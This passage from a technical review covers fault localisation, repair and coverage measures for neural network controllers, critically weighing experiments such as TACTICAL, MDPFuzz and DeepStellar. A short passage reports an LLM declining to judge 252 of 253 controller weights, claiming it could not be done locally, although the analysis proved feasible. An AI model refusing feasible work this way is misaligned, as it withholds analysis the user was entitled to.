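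They then replaced each weight in turn with a random value from the range of the network's existing weights. They kept the altered controller if it passed between 10% and 90% of the tests, and otherwise tried another value, up to 20 times. This produced 532 controllers with one fault. Combining these faults at random produced 1,750 controllers with two faults and 1,222 with three, for a total of 3,504 faulty versions. The 12 benchmarks have 5,225 weights in total (counting a controller once for each requirement), so only about one weight in ten yielded a usable fault. The experiment leaves out weights whose alteration changed almost nothing or broke nearly every run.

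Lyu and colleagues used 716 of the faulty versions to choose the settings and the other 2,788 to evaluate them. For each version, they lengthened the list of suspicious neurons from one neuron to 20% of the network and recorded the share of the altered neurons it contained at each length. The score is the area under the curve of that share against list length, which is roughly the average share found. Choosing neurons at random scores about 0.10, because the expected share rises steadily from near 0 to 0.20 as the list grows.

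### How well the rankings worked

The table gives the scores for four of the benchmarks and the plain average over all 12. The cruise benchmark has the smaller controller and the requirement that allows five seconds to recover. Steam A has four layers of ten neurons, and steam B has four layers of fifteen.

| Measure | Fuel | Cruise | Steam A | Steam B | Average of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive differential | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.280 | 0.100 | 0.211 |
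| Instant neuron | 0.268 | 0.085 | 0.279 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| Monotonic increase | 0.198 | 0.111 | 0.282 | 0.132 | 0.193 |
| Timed neuron | 0.247 | 0.084 | 0.268 | 0.101 | 0.190 |
| Instant top-k | 0.194 | 0.105 | 0.271 | 0.172 | 0.181 |
| Negative differential | 0.180 | 0.104 | 0.279 | 0.100 | 0.176 |
| Timed top-k | 0.146 | 0.109 | 0.335 | 0.169 | 0.169 |
| Monotonic decrease | 0.179 | 0.091 | 0.311 | 0.100 | 0.168 |
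| Random choice | 0.099 | 0.100 | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.100 |

All eight measures beat random choice on average, by a margin that Lyu and colleagues classify as large. Positive differential was the best measure on seven of the 12 benchmarks. On the fuel benchmark it scored 0.295, three times the score of random choice, but its lists still contained less than a third of the altered neurons on average.

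The results give little support to the idea that a neuron matters most when it stays active. Instant neuron coverage, which ignores the order of the control steps, came second, and both timed measures had lower averages than their instant counterparts. Lyu and colleagues suggest that a neuron is gaining influence on the action when its output rises and losing influence when its output falls. They attribute the poor result of timed top-k to its inability to distinguish among the $k$ neurons it counts as active.

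However, timed top-k also achieved the highest score on any benchmark, 0.335 on steam A, so it is hard to recommend one measure for every controller. A tester can instead repeat the experiment on a small scale by planting a few dozen faults in a controller that passes its tests and checking which measure finds them.

The table from Lyu and colleagues shows three of the eight measures below random choice on the cruise benchmark and four of the eight, including positive differential, on steam B. They understate this problem when they write that random choice had the second and third lowest value in these cases.

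Instant neuron, positive differential and negative differential all score 0.0997 on steam B, probably because nearly every neuron met all three conditions in nearly every run. The 0% threshold makes this more likely. If so, all the neurons have the same suspiciousness score, and their order in the list depends on how the software breaks ties. Counting the distinct scores in a ranking would expose the problem before an engineer spends time on the neurons at the top.

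The statistical tests behind the overall ranking are also weaker than they look, because the pairs of results they compare are far from independent. Each comparison uses 19,516 pairs, from 2,788 faulty versions and seven scores, but the versions with two and three faults reuse the single faults, and all the versions come from 12 benchmarks. The difference between 0.211 and 0.200 could easily change with other controllers. It is safer to conclude that more tests help, since each increase of 20 tests, from 20 up to 100, improved the rankings slightly.

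### Repairing the suspicious neurons

Lyu and colleagues next checked whether changing the neurons on the list could fix a controller. They used ContrRep, a repair tool that optimises the weights of those neurons. It maintains 40 candidate sets of weights, combines them into new ones, and keeps those that pass more tests. With 100 tests, 50 generations require about 200,000 simulated runs.

They repaired 12 controllers with planted faults and six whose faults came from training. They produced the six by trying different network sizes and training algorithms until a trained controller failed some of its tests. Before repair, the controllers with planted faults passed between 12% and 85% of their tests, and the other six passed between 53% and 89%. After repair, all 18 passed every test.

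That figure comes from the same tests that ContrRep had optimised for. Lyu and colleagues report no runs from outside the suite, so the result doesn't show how the repaired controllers respond to a lead car that behaves differently. Even 100 new runs without a failure would only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate was below about 3%. A tester can easily get better evidence by setting aside some runs, including failing ones, before locating the fault, and using them only to judge the repair.

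The experiment also lacks a control in which ContrRep repairs randomly chosen neurons, so it is unclear how much the ranking contributed. On steam B, where positive differential located the altered neurons no better than chance, repairing the neurons it picked still raised three controllers from 82%, 12% and 17% to 100%. Positive differential may have located the altered neurons in those three, since its score is an average over many faulty versions. But a search that can adjust dozens of weights may also be able to compensate for a fault elsewhere in the network.

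An earlier experiment points the same way. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Search-Based Repair of DNN Controllers of AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, altered ten weights in each of four controllers and gave ContrRep exactly those ten to repair. They then repeated the repair with sound weights added to the list. The table shows the average share of tests passed over ten attempts:

| Controller | Before repair | Ten faulty weights | With two sound weights | With four sound weights |
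|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise 1 | 20% | 80.6% | 83.8% | 91.5% |
| Cruise 2 | 24% | 80.5% | 81.4% | 73.2% |
| Fuel 1 | 52% | 71.6% | 78.0% | 82.6% |
| Fuel 2 | 35% | 72.9% | 43.8% | 59.6% |

A successful repair doesn't prove that the list was right. On two of the controllers, a less accurate list led to a better repair. The 2024 paper attributes this to the size of the search, because ContrRep keeps more candidates when it has more weights to adjust. In this experiment, ContrRep was also limited to values between half and twice each weight's faulty value. If an alteration had turned a weight of 0.5 into −0.8, the search could not restore it and had to compensate with other weights.

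Repairs can also break tests that passed before. On Fuel 2 with four sound weights added, ContrRep broke 36% of these tests, because it maximises the total number of passing tests without preserving any particular result. For a controller already in use, an engineer may prefer a repair that fixes fewer failures but breaks no passing tests.

Some newer methods check the repair with a proof instead of a test suite. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) presents ReachECO, which uses reachability analysis, a calculation of all the states a system could enter. When this analysis fails to establish safety, ReachECO changes the controller only in the input regions that the analysis encountered. The experiments so far cover systems with few state variables. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) repairs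 a controller together with a certificate, a function used to prove safety, and requires the pair to pass formal verification. In its experiments, repair could be impossible if the repair region was too small and was slow if the region was too large.

### Correlation and cause

A high suspiciousness score means that a neuron tends to be active in runs that fail. Suppose a cruise controller fails mainly when the lead car brakes hard, because one neuron with a bad weight delays the response. Other neurons that respond correctly to a shrinking gap will be active in most failing runs and few passing ones, so they get high scores. The neuron with the bad weight may fail by staying inactive when it should respond, in which case it gets a low score because all the scores increase with activity in failing runs.

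To check whether a suspicious neuron contributes to a fault, an engineer can rerun the failing tests with the neuron's output held at its average from the passing runs. If the failures disappear, but persist when other neurons in the layer are held at their own averages, the neuron probably contributes to the fault. Testing eight suspicious neurons on 20 failing runs takes 160 simulations, plus those for the comparison neurons.

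In *Causal Repair of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lu, Ruchkin and colleagues (2023) take a more formal approach and examine the network's overall behaviour rather than its individual neurons. They describe this behaviour as a table of inputs and outputs, and model how its entries affect whether the system meets the requirement. They then search for a change to the table that would have made the system meet the requirement. That change identifies a cause and specifies the repair.

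### Planted faults and real ones

All of TACTICAL's accuracy figures come from planted faults. For the six controllers whose faults arose during training, nobody knows which neurons were faulty, so Lyu and colleagues could only test whether repair worked.

Pearson, Campos and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating and improving fault localization*, tested ten published claims about which fault localisation methods work better than others on ordinary software. Their results on 2,995 planted faults supported seven of the claims. On 310 real faults from the same programs, four of the ten comparisons were reversed and the other six showed no significant difference. Tarantula performed about as well on the real faults as three of its rivals. TACTICAL's ranking of the seven scores, and probably its ranking of the eight measures, may be just as unreliable.

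The way Lyu and colleagues planted the faults adds to the doubt. In *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025) compared faults made by altering a network after training, as in TACTICAL's experiment, with faults made by introducing a mistake into the data or the training program beforehand. They measured how far the inputs that revealed an artificial fault also revealed a real one. Faults introduced before training resembled real ones much more closely. The real faults came from deep learning in general, not from controllers, but the likely reason for this difference applies to both. A mistake in the training data can affect every weight, while altering one weight directly affects only one neuron.

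Introducing faults before training takes a lot of computation because each faulty network requires a new training run. *TensorMutation* (2026) tries to avoid these runs by using a second neural network to predict how such a fault would change the weights. That network was trained on artificial faults, though, because reproducible real ones are scarce.

Sometimes a controller fails even though none of its neurons is faulty in any useful sense. In *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller*, Oksanen (2026) tested a steering network with 253 weights and biases that worked well on the tractor he had trained it for. On a simulated tractor with slower steering, it failed on 352 of 512 paths. Two large language models, GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI and Claude Fable 5.1 from Anthropic, then rewrote the weights directly, each with up to 25 attempts and feedback from 64 other paths. On the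 512 paths, which the models had not seen, Astra's version never failed and Fable's failed once. Astra had changed 144 of the 253 values, and Fable had set 227 to zero and replaced the rest. A smaller repair may exist, but neither model traced the failure to a few neurons.

Oksanen also asked both models about individual weights in a similar network. In one test, Astra declined to judge 252 of the 253 weights on the grounds that a single weight's closed-loop effect can't be determined locally. In another, he asked how each weight affected closed-loop stability. Both models left out five weights that had no effect in that analysis. Of the other 248, Astra got the direction of the effect right for all and Fable for 227. The effect of a single weight can therefore be worked out, at least for a network this small, but the calculation has to include the plant. TACTICAL's scores reflect the plant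 only through its influence on neuron outputs, the pass or fail verdict and when a violation begins.

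## Checking whether coverage predicts failures

A team that reports 80% timed top-k coverage for one test suite and 60% for another usually wants to conclude that the first suite is better. That conclusion assumes that, of two suites that take the same time to run, the one with higher coverage finds more faults. The results for FalsifAI and TACTICAL don't settle whether this is true, because FalsifAI used coverage to choose starting points for a search and TACTICAL used neuron activity to rank possible causes after a failure. Most of the direct evidence comes from image classifiers and from agents that learn by trial and error, and much of it counts against the assumption.

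### Evidence from classifiers

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested six image classifiers and two networks that steer a car from camera frames. They built 2,095 test suites of 100 images each, using two attack algorithms to turn ordinary images into adversarial ones. They added a term to each attack that rewarded spreading activity evenly across a layer's neurons, which raised neuron coverage. They measured how well a suite found defects by the share of its images that the network got wrong.

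Eight networks, two attacks and four coverage thresholds gave 64 correlations between coverage and that score. Only two were strongly positive (0.7 or more), and 33 were negative. Both strongly positive correlations came from the same digit recogniser under the same attack, at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5. At a threshold of 0, the correlation for that network and attack was −0.67. Higher coverage also tended to go with less natural-looking images.

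Every suite had 100 images, so suite size can't explain these results, but the way the experiment raised coverage may explain some of them. An attack that also has to activate the network's neurons more evenly will probably fool the network less often. The average share of wrong answers was 65% without the extra term for even activation and 35% when that term had its greatest weight. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about what happens when testers deliberately raise coverage than about two ordinary suites that happen to differ in it. Harel-Canada and colleagues say that neuron coverage isn't useless, but warn against making it the objective of test generation.

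Other experiments avoid this problem. A survey by Guo and colleagues lists 19 empirical studies of coverage-guided testing, published between 2019 and 2025. Li and colleagues (2019) found no significant correlation between neuron coverage and the error rate on natural images. They attributed the apparent success of high-coverage suites to the adversarial images in them. Yan and colleagues (2024) built suites of equal size with different proportions of adversarial images and found that measures based on neuron outputs did not correlate with the number of errors. Zhou and colleagues (2025) found some correlations, but these were not consistent across datasets, suite sizes and ways of altering the inputs.

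Nine studies in the survey added error-revealing inputs to a suite and measured the change in coverage without controlling for suite size. Only five kept the size constant by replacing some of the inputs. When a suite grows, coverage may rise simply because there are more inputs.

### Evidence from agents that act over time

A reinforcement learning agent is closer to a controller. It reads a state, chooses an action, reads the next state, and learns from rewards. In *Does Neuron Coverage Matter for Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), Trujillo, Linares-Vásquez and colleagues trained two such agents on Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The correlation between neuron coverage and total reward was −0.06 for one agent and −0.56 for the other. They concluded that good coverage doesn't necessarily mean success at the task.

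For a tester, however, the negative correlation could be useful. A low reward in Mountain Car means that the car reached the top late or not at all, so the second agent's runs with higher coverage tended to go worse, and those are the runs a tester wants to find. But the correlation compares single runs rather than suites, and the runs appear to come from training, when the agent's weights were still changing. It is therefore weak evidence for or against the assumption.

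Tappler and Lorber (2024), in *Bridging the Gap Between Models in RL*, compared test suites for an agent that plays the video game Super Mario Bros. They learned a model of how the game responds to actions and used it to select tests in several ways. Intelligent selection found more failures but did not necessarily produce high neuron coverage. A suite can therefore be good at finding failures without high coverage, but the comparison does not show whether raising its coverage would have made it better.

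The evidence closest to the timed measures concerns MDPFuzz, a search method that Pang and colleagues presented in 2022. Its coverage measure estimates how unfamiliar a run's sequence of states is. It uses each state together with the next one, so the order of the states matters, but it does not use neuron outputs. Pang and colleagues reported that the search found more failures with this guidance than without it.

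*Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment and reached a different conclusion. It found serious bugs in the original code. For example, in one system the program stored each run's final state instead of its starting state, so later tests began where earlier ones had ended. With the bugs fixed, the search without coverage found more failures in three of the four original systems. The exception was CARLA, a driving simulator.

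Mazouni and colleagues then rewrote both searches from scratch and gave each 5,000 tests on seven systems. The version without coverage found at least as many failures on all seven, including 33% more on CARLA. Because both had the same number of tests, the time needed to compute coverage can't explain the difference. They also tried 20 combinations of settings for the coverage model, and none justified using it. Both versions beat random testing on six of the systems, so the search itself was useful.

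### Counting failures per hour and per test

Computing coverage takes time, so a method that uses it can look worse when methods get equal time than when they run equal numbers of tests. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) reported enough data to make both comparisons. They ran five search methods and random testing for 12 hours each on three tasks and repeated every experiment five times. The table shows four of the methods on two of the tasks, a walking robot and a car in CARLA. "Kinds" is the number of clusters the researchers found when they grouped similar failing runs.

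| Method | Robot: failures | Robot: per 100 tests | Robot: kinds | Car: failures | Car: per 100 tests | Car: kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 8,026 | 1.8 | 15.8 | 157 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz, updated | 11,945 | 3.3 | 13.0 | 291 | 15.2 | 2.0 |
| QDFuzz | 7,330 | 5.6 | 16.4 | 195 | 9.0 | 4.2 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 97 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 77 | 3.8 | 8.4 |

SeqDivFuzz stops a run early if its sequence of states resembles earlier ones. On the robot, it found 97 failures in the time random testing took to find 8,026, mainly because it completed only a sixtieth as many tests. It also found fewer failures per test, but the difference was much smaller. Kang and colleagues attribute its weak results to its reliance on state coverage, which earlier work had found to be poorly related to crashes.

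QDFuzz searches for failures that differ in behaviour. It found fewer failures per hour than random testing on the robot but three times as many per test. The first figure matters more to a team with a fast simulator, and the second to a team that tests on a real vehicle. MDPFuzz's lead is not evidence that coverage helps find failures, because Kang and colleagues used an updated version, chosen after the replication had shown that simpler guidance often worked better.

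### Better measures and other uses

Defenders of coverage can reply that the early measures were crude. In 2023 Yuan and colleagues proposed NeuraL Coverage (NLC), which analyzes a whole layer at a time. It uses the covariance matrix of the neurons' outputs to measure how widely they vary across the tests and how they vary together, rather than counting neurons above a threshold. According to Guo and colleagues, the same work set out eight requirements for a coverage measure. Some concern practical matters, such as whether the measure depends on knowledge from training and whether a tester can update it as new tests arrive.

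NLC should depend much less on suite size than a count of covered neurons does, because a larger random sample doesn't have a larger variance on average. But NLC uses a covariance matrix, which ignores the order of the samples. The worked trace and its shuffled version would therefore get the same NLC value, even though their timed top-2 coverage was 50% and 0%. A tester could make NLC reflect behaviour over time by applying it to windows of several control steps instead of single steps, but that would in effect be a new measure and would need its own validation.

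Surprise coverage did better than neuron coverage in the experiment by Yan and colleagues. It measures how far a test's neuron outputs lie from those seen in training. In suites of equal size, it rose with the proportion of error-revealing images, perhaps partly because adversarial images are unusual by design. It responded only weakly to the number of different classes in a suite, while neuron coverage rose with that number, especially when the suite contained few classes.

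This last result suggests that neuron coverage may be useful for stopping a search from repeating the same kind of test, even if it is a poor score for a finished suite. The table's results for the car also support this. SeqDivFuzz found the fewest failures there but 8.4 kinds of them, while MDPFuzz found nearly four times as many failures but only 2.0 kinds. In a further experiment on the robot, Kang and colleagues retrained the agent separately on each method's failures. Retraining on SeqDivFuzz's failures was the only case in which all six methods found fewer failures afterwards.

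The support is uneven, though. On the robot, SeqDivFuzz's failures fell into only 2.0 clusters, compared with 15.8 for random testing, and its failure count for the car varied by about two-thirds between repeats. It also measures diversity using states, not neurons. To justify recording neuron outputs, a team would have to show that neuron coverage diversifies tests better than spreading out the inputs does.

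Spreading out inputs can be a strong competitor. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, placed each new test in the emptiest part of the input space and gave priority to the conditions that looked hardest for the task. They counted the tests needed to find a first failure and averaged over 20 repeats:

| Task | Their method | Random testing | Best of four other methods |
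|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 63 | 492 | 658 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 70 | 533 | 567 |
| Mountain Car | 444 | 2,177 | 96 |
| Walking humanoid robot | 525 | 1,261 | 1,117 |

On the first two tasks, random testing beat all four other methods, including MDPFuzz. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of spreading tests out from the benefit of knowing which conditions are hard. On Mountain Car, the failures were not quite where Lin and colleagues had expected, and MDPFuzz needed far fewer tests than their method. Still, their method doesn't need access to the network, so it is a fair baseline for measures that do.

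### How far the results apply to timed measures

The classifier results are most relevant to the two instant measures, which apply the older single-input measures to the pooled control steps. Even for these, the match is imperfect, because most of the classifier experiments caused errors by altering pixels, whereas a cruise control may fail a test in an ordinary situation, such as a lead car braking twice.

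The results are weaker evidence about the timed measures. Timed coverage depends on how long neurons stay active, so it could be related to control failures caused by holding an action too long or starting it too late, even if instant coverage isn't. MDPFuzz also took time into account without gaining from it, but its coverage model is so different that the replication can't rule out a benefit from timed top-k coverage.

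One reason to doubt that coverage predicts failures is that both timed and instant measures count a neuron as covered whether the network's behaviour at that moment was right or wrong. Suppose a neuron stays in the top 3 of its layer for a full second whenever the car brakes. One gentle, safe braking manoeuvre covers it, and the suite gets no further credit for the hard braking that would reveal a fault.

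Network size also matters. One classifier that Harel-Canada and colleagues tested has 563,210 neurons, while the smaller cruise controller has 40. With so few neurons, coverage can take only 41 values, so many suites that test different things will have the same coverage percentage.

The most likely sources of independent evidence on the timed measures contain none. As Guo and colleagues describe the 19 empirical studies, none tests a timed measure, although their literature search ended in April 2025. The work on FalsifAI and TACTICAL comes from overlapping groups of researchers, and Shi and colleagues, a separate group, did not include FalsifAI in their comparison. A team that wants to rely on timed coverage should therefore check whether it predicts failures in its own system.

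### How suite size can create a correlation

Suppose that a team has 20 faulty versions of a 40-neuron cruise controller and wants to know whether coverage predicts how many of them a suite reveals. It draws four random suites of 10 runs, four of 30 and four of 90, with these (invented) results:

| Runs in each suite | Coverage of the four suites | Faults found by the four suites |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40%, 40%, 50%, 50% | 4, 6, 4, 6 |
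| 30 | 55%, 55%, 65%, 65% | 8, 10, 8, 10 |
| 90 | 70%, 70%, 80%, 80% | 12, 14, 12, 14 |

Across all 12 suites, the correlation between coverage and faults found is 0.89, so the team might conclude that coverage is an excellent predictor.

Among the suites of 30 runs, the two with 55% coverage found 8 and 10 faults, and the two with 65% also found 8 and 10, so the correlation between coverage and faults found is 0. The correlation is also 0 among the suites of 10 runs and among those of 90. A team that had already decided to execute 30 runs would find no more faults on average by choosing a suite with higher coverage.

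The overall correlation arises because each additional run is another chance to cover a neuron and another chance to reveal a fault. If a random run has probability $p$ of revealing a particular fault, a suite of $n$ independent runs reveals it with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p$ = 5%, the probability is 40% for 10 runs, 79% for 30 and 99% for 90. The same formula applies to covering a neuron, even one unrelated to the fault. Longer runs have a similar effect because they contain more windows in which a neuron can qualify, so the runs should also be equally long.

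### A check on a team's own controller

The following procedure uses 2,000 input signals, 40 faulty controllers and suites of 50 runs. These numbers are only an example, but they keep the total within about 80,000 simulations, which is fewer than ContrRep used for one of the repairs described earlier.

1. **Fix the settings.** Choose the measure, $k$, the threshold and the duration before looking at any results on faults.
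2. **Build a pool of tests.** Generate 2,000 signals of equal length, run them on the original controller, and keep those that pass. Record which neurons each run covers, its robustness, and a few features of its input, such as how hard and how often the lead car brakes.
3. **Make faulty controllers.** Introduce mistakes before training where possible, for example by leaving hard braking out of the training data, because such faults resemble real ones more closely than altered weights do.
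4. **Run every signal on every faulty controller.** Record which signals make which controller fail.
5. **Assemble suites of 50 runs.** Select some for high neuron coverage, some for low coverage, some at random, and some for an even spread of input features.
6. **Compare how many faults each kind of suite finds.** Look each result up in the record from step 4.

Keeping only signals that the original controller passes removes impossible tests, such as one where a car cuts in too close for any controller to keep the gap. It also means that any failure in step 4 comes from the changed controller. Kang and colleagues used a similar safeguard and counted a failure only if a separately trained agent succeeded on the same test.

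Coverage should be measured on the original controller for every suite. A faulty controller has different neuron outputs, and its run may end early in a collision, which would lower its coverage. Measuring coverage on the faulty controller would mix the effect of the fault with the quality of the suite.

The faults must be hard enough to find that some suites miss them. A random suite of 50 runs has a 99.5% chance of revealing a fault that affects 10% of runs, so the planted faults used to evaluate TACTICAL, which made at least 10% of tests fail, would be too easy to find here. Faults that affect between 1% and 3% of runs are better, since a random suite of 50 would find them between 39% and 78% of the time.

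With 40 neurons, a 50-run suite selected for coverage may stop gaining coverage after ten runs. The other 40 runs would then be chosen arbitrarily, and the suite would behave much like a random one. To avoid this, the program can clear its record of covered neurons and start another round of selection, so that coverage guides the choice of all 50 runs.

High-coverage suites will probably reveal more faults than low-coverage ones, but that alone is weak evidence that coverage predicts failures. The low-coverage suites may consist of uneventful runs behind a steady lead car, which would reveal few faults regardless of the neuron outputs. Comparing with random suites shows whether selecting for coverage helps, and comparing with evenly spread inputs shows whether the neuron outputs are needed. A suite of the 50 runs with the lowest robustness on the original controller would also be a useful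 comparison, because most teams compute robustness anyway.

An average over a few repeats can be far from the true value. Lin and colleagues found 112 failures in 100,000 random tests of the humanoid robot, which implies a first failure after about 890 tests on average, but in their 20 repeats random testing took 1,261 on average. The record from step 4 avoids this problem because a program can draw thousands of test suites from it without running any simulations.

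But drawing more suites doesn't make up for having few faults. The team should compare the two kinds of suite fault by fault and count how often each does better. If the high-coverage suites do better on 26 of 40 faults, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in twelve. Ten faults caused by the same gap in the training data may provide little more evidence than one.

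Kinds of failure are worth counting as well as faults. An engineer may learn less from a suite that reveals a fault only through late braking than from one that also reveals it through needless acceleration. *DreamTest* (2026), which presents a method for testing learned agents, measures this variety by grouping similar runs and counting how many groups each method reaches under a fixed simulation budget.

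To find out whether the timed measure adds anything to the instant one, the team can compare pairs of suites with the same size and the same instant top-k coverage but different timed coverage. If the suites with higher timed coverage find no more faults, the measure's duration parameter isn't helping on that controller.

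## Other things a test suite can cover

If neuron coverage doesn't predict failures on a controller, testers need another way to judge what their tests have missed. They can also record the controller's memory (if it has one), its actions, the plant's state, the signals between components, and the input signal. Researchers have proposed coverage measures for each of these, and most don't require access to the network.

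### Controllers with memory

A feedforward controller stores nothing between steps, so the past affects its actions only through the state of the plant. A recurrent controller, such as the one in the competition's steam condenser, also has a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates at every step and uses at the next. The same input can therefore lead to different actions, depending on earlier inputs.

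Unrolling the network treats each execution as a further set of layers, so that ordinary neuron coverage can be applied to the whole run. But the number of layers then depends on the length of the input, as *DeepCruiser* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2018) points out. With 40 neurons and a sampling period of 0.1 seconds, a 50-second run would have 20,000 neurons to cover and a 30-second run would have 12,000.

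*DeepStellar* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2019) measures coverage of the hidden states instead. It runs the training data through the network and records the hidden state at every step. Principal component analysis then reduces each hidden state, which may have thousands of numbers, to the few combinations of those numbers that vary most. DeepStellar divides the range of each combination into equal intervals to form a grid, and counts all hidden states in the same cell as one abstract state. Basic state coverage is the share of the abstract states visited in training that the tests also visit. Basic transition coverage is the same share for moves from one abstract state to the next. For one network that recognises handwritten digits, a grid with three dimensions and ten intervals in each had 1,000 cells. The training data visited 632 of them and made 6,186 different transitions.

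Two variants can measure coverage of rare behaviour. Boundary coverage counts cells that training never visited but that lie within a few cells of those it did. Weighted coverage counts some states more than others. By default, *DeepStellar* gives the most weight to the states that training visited most often, and 100 ordinary images already reached 96% coverage with those weights. A tester who wants rare states to count more has to invert the weights.

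Du and colleagues used these measures to guide a search for altered digit images that the network would misread. Each search ran for six hours, and the table shows averages over five repeats:

| Guidance | State coverage | Transition coverage | Misread images found |
|---|---|---|---|
| State coverage | 97.8% | 53.4% | 87,596 |
| Transition coverage | 97.8% | 96.4% | 41,614 |
| None (random) | 86.2% | 73.9% | 2,219 |
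| Neuron coverage of the unrolled network | 65.4% | 26.2% | 300 |

Testing guided by state coverage found 39 times as many misread images as random testing, although its transition coverage was 20 points lower. A second network showed the same pattern. A tester comparing the finished suites by transition coverage would have chosen the random one. The search added only correctly read images to its queue, so the coverage figures may leave out the failures, which could partly explain the lower transition coverage. The 87,596 failures may also be less varied than one would expect from so many, since they all came from the same 100 starting images.

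Transition coverage would need some adjustment for a controller. The hidden state may barely change in 0.1 seconds, so most transitions would lead from a cell back to itself. Counting only moves between different cells, or comparing states a second apart, would be more informative. With either change, a tester could also apply the measure to a feedforward controller by building the grid from the controller's inputs instead of a hidden state. A transition would then show how the plant changed those inputs.

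### Patterns in the memory over time

*Coverage Guided Testing for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) presents TESTRNN, a tool for testing long short-term memory networks, a common type of recurrent network. It has one coverage measure for sudden changes in the network's memory and another for longer patterns.

Step-wise coverage looks for sudden changes. At each step $t$, the tool adds up the positive numbers in the network's hidden output to get $\xi_t^+$ and the negative ones to get $\xi_t^-$. The change since the previous step is

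$$\Delta_t = |\xi_t^+ - \xi_{t-1}^+| + |\xi_t^- - \xi_{t-1}^-|$$

A step counts as covered if at least one test makes this change exceed a threshold that the tool scales using the training data. In a network that judges film reviews, words such as "horrible" and "fun" caused larger changes than "movie" or "had".

Changes can cancel out in the sums. If one number rises from 0.2 to 0.5 while another falls from 0.5 to 0.2, their total stays at 0.7 and $\Delta_t$ is 0. The measure also treats each step number as a separate target. That makes sense when the network reads an image row by row, because step 12 is always row 12, but step 300 of a drive has no fixed meaning.

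Temporal coverage measures longer patterns. The tool takes a curve such as $\xi_t^+$ over a range of steps, divides it into equal segments, averages each segment and replaces the average with a letter for its level. A curve with five segments might become the word "acbab". Coverage is the share of possible words that the tests have produced. With three letters and five segments there are $3^5$ = 243 words, and with ten segments there are 59,049. *testRNN* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), a shorter paper on an earlier version of the tool, limits the number to 64 by using only six steps and two letters.

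Huang and colleagues report that TESTRNN can also achieve good coverage on *DeepStellar*'s measures, but that *DeepStellar* cannot do the same on TESTRNN's. Neither their experiments nor those of Du and colleagues included a controller in a closed loop.

The word method doesn't require a recurrent network, so a tester can also apply it to a feedforward controller's actions. With "b" for braking, "c" for cruising and "a" for accelerating, a run that brakes first and accelerates last becomes "bca", and the reverse becomes "acb". None of the eight neuron measures could reliably distinguish two such runs.

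*RNN-Test* (2019) has a simpler measure, which counts a hidden number as covered if it is the largest in its layer at some step. This is instant top-k coverage with $k$ = 1, applied to the memory.

### States and actions

A policy is the rule by which a trained agent chooses an action in each state. Guo and colleagues' survey includes three measures for learned policies: state coverage, action coverage and state-action coverage. For a cruise controller, a tester could divide the gap, the car's own speed and the lead car's speed into ten ranges each, and the action into five. This gives 1,000 states, 5 actions and 5,000 state-action pairs. All three measures need only a log of the controller's inputs and commands.

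Action coverage is easy to compute but saturates quickly, since one busy run may include all five actions. State-action coverage can show that the controller has braked hard at a short gap but never at a long one.

For a feedforward controller, though, many of the pairs are impossible. The network gives only one action for each exact input, so a state can appear with different actions only if its cell contains several inputs or omits something the controller reads. As the cells get smaller, state-action coverage becomes the same as state coverage. A low percentage may therefore mean only that the controller is consistent, so the total of 5,000 pairs is a poor target.

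The number of cells also grows quickly with the number of signals. Four signals with ten ranges each give 10,000 cells, and eight give 100 million. *Assessing and Accelerating Coverage in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) therefore projects the states onto fewer dimensions before measuring coverage. The resulting figure doesn't reflect any differences between states that the projection removes.

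### The plant's state space

Fixed cells treat two states on either side of a boundary as completely different, however close they are. In 2022, Sheikhi, Kim and colleagues, in *Coverage-Guided Fuzz Testing for Cyber-Physical Systems*, proposed a score that avoids this. The tester chooses which quantities matter and sets their limits. The software places a bell curve with an area of 1 at every state the tests reached, takes the highest curve at each point, and computes the total area underneath:

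$$S(Y) = \int_B \max_{y \in Y} \mathcal{N}(P(y), \sigma^2)(b)\, db$$

$Y$ is the set of states, $P$ reduces each state to the chosen quantities, $B$ is the region within the limits, and $\sigma$ sets the width of the curves. A state identical to one already in $Y$ adds nothing to the score, a similar one adds a little, and one very different from all of them adds almost 1.

*Coverage Explorer* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) gives an example on a scale from 0 to 100. States at 20 and 60 score about 2, and adding a third state at 25 raises the score to about 2.595, which implies a width $\sigma$ of about 3. At that width, moving the third state to 22 would lower the score to 2.26, and moving it to 40 would raise the score to almost 3.

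The score cannot exceed $1/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$, because no curve is higher than that. In this example the maximum is about 13.3, so a score of 2.595 is roughly 20% of it. Dividing by the maximum makes scores computed with different curve widths easier to interpret, although the plant may be unable to reach part of the region.

The 2022 paper applies the score only to states where something went wrong, such as the positions at which a simulated racing car crashed, so a high score means that the failures are varied. Its method scored higher than three other test generators, but its search was designed to raise the score, so the result doesn't show that the score predicts anything else. *Coverage Explorer* instead applies the score to all the states that the tests reach. It learns an approximate linear model of the plant from earlier runs, picks a target in a poorly explored area and uses the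 model to work out inputs that should take the plant there.

Neither method looks inside the controller. The score also takes a set of states, so it ignores their order.

### Features of internal signals

Engineers often build a control system in Simulink as blocks joined by lines that carry signals. Covering every signal is too easy. *Signal Feature Coverage and Testing for CPS Dataflow Models* (Bartocci, Mariani and colleagues, 2025) reports that one random test covered every signal in a model of an automatic transmission. In four other models, about nine tests on average covered more than 90% of the signals.

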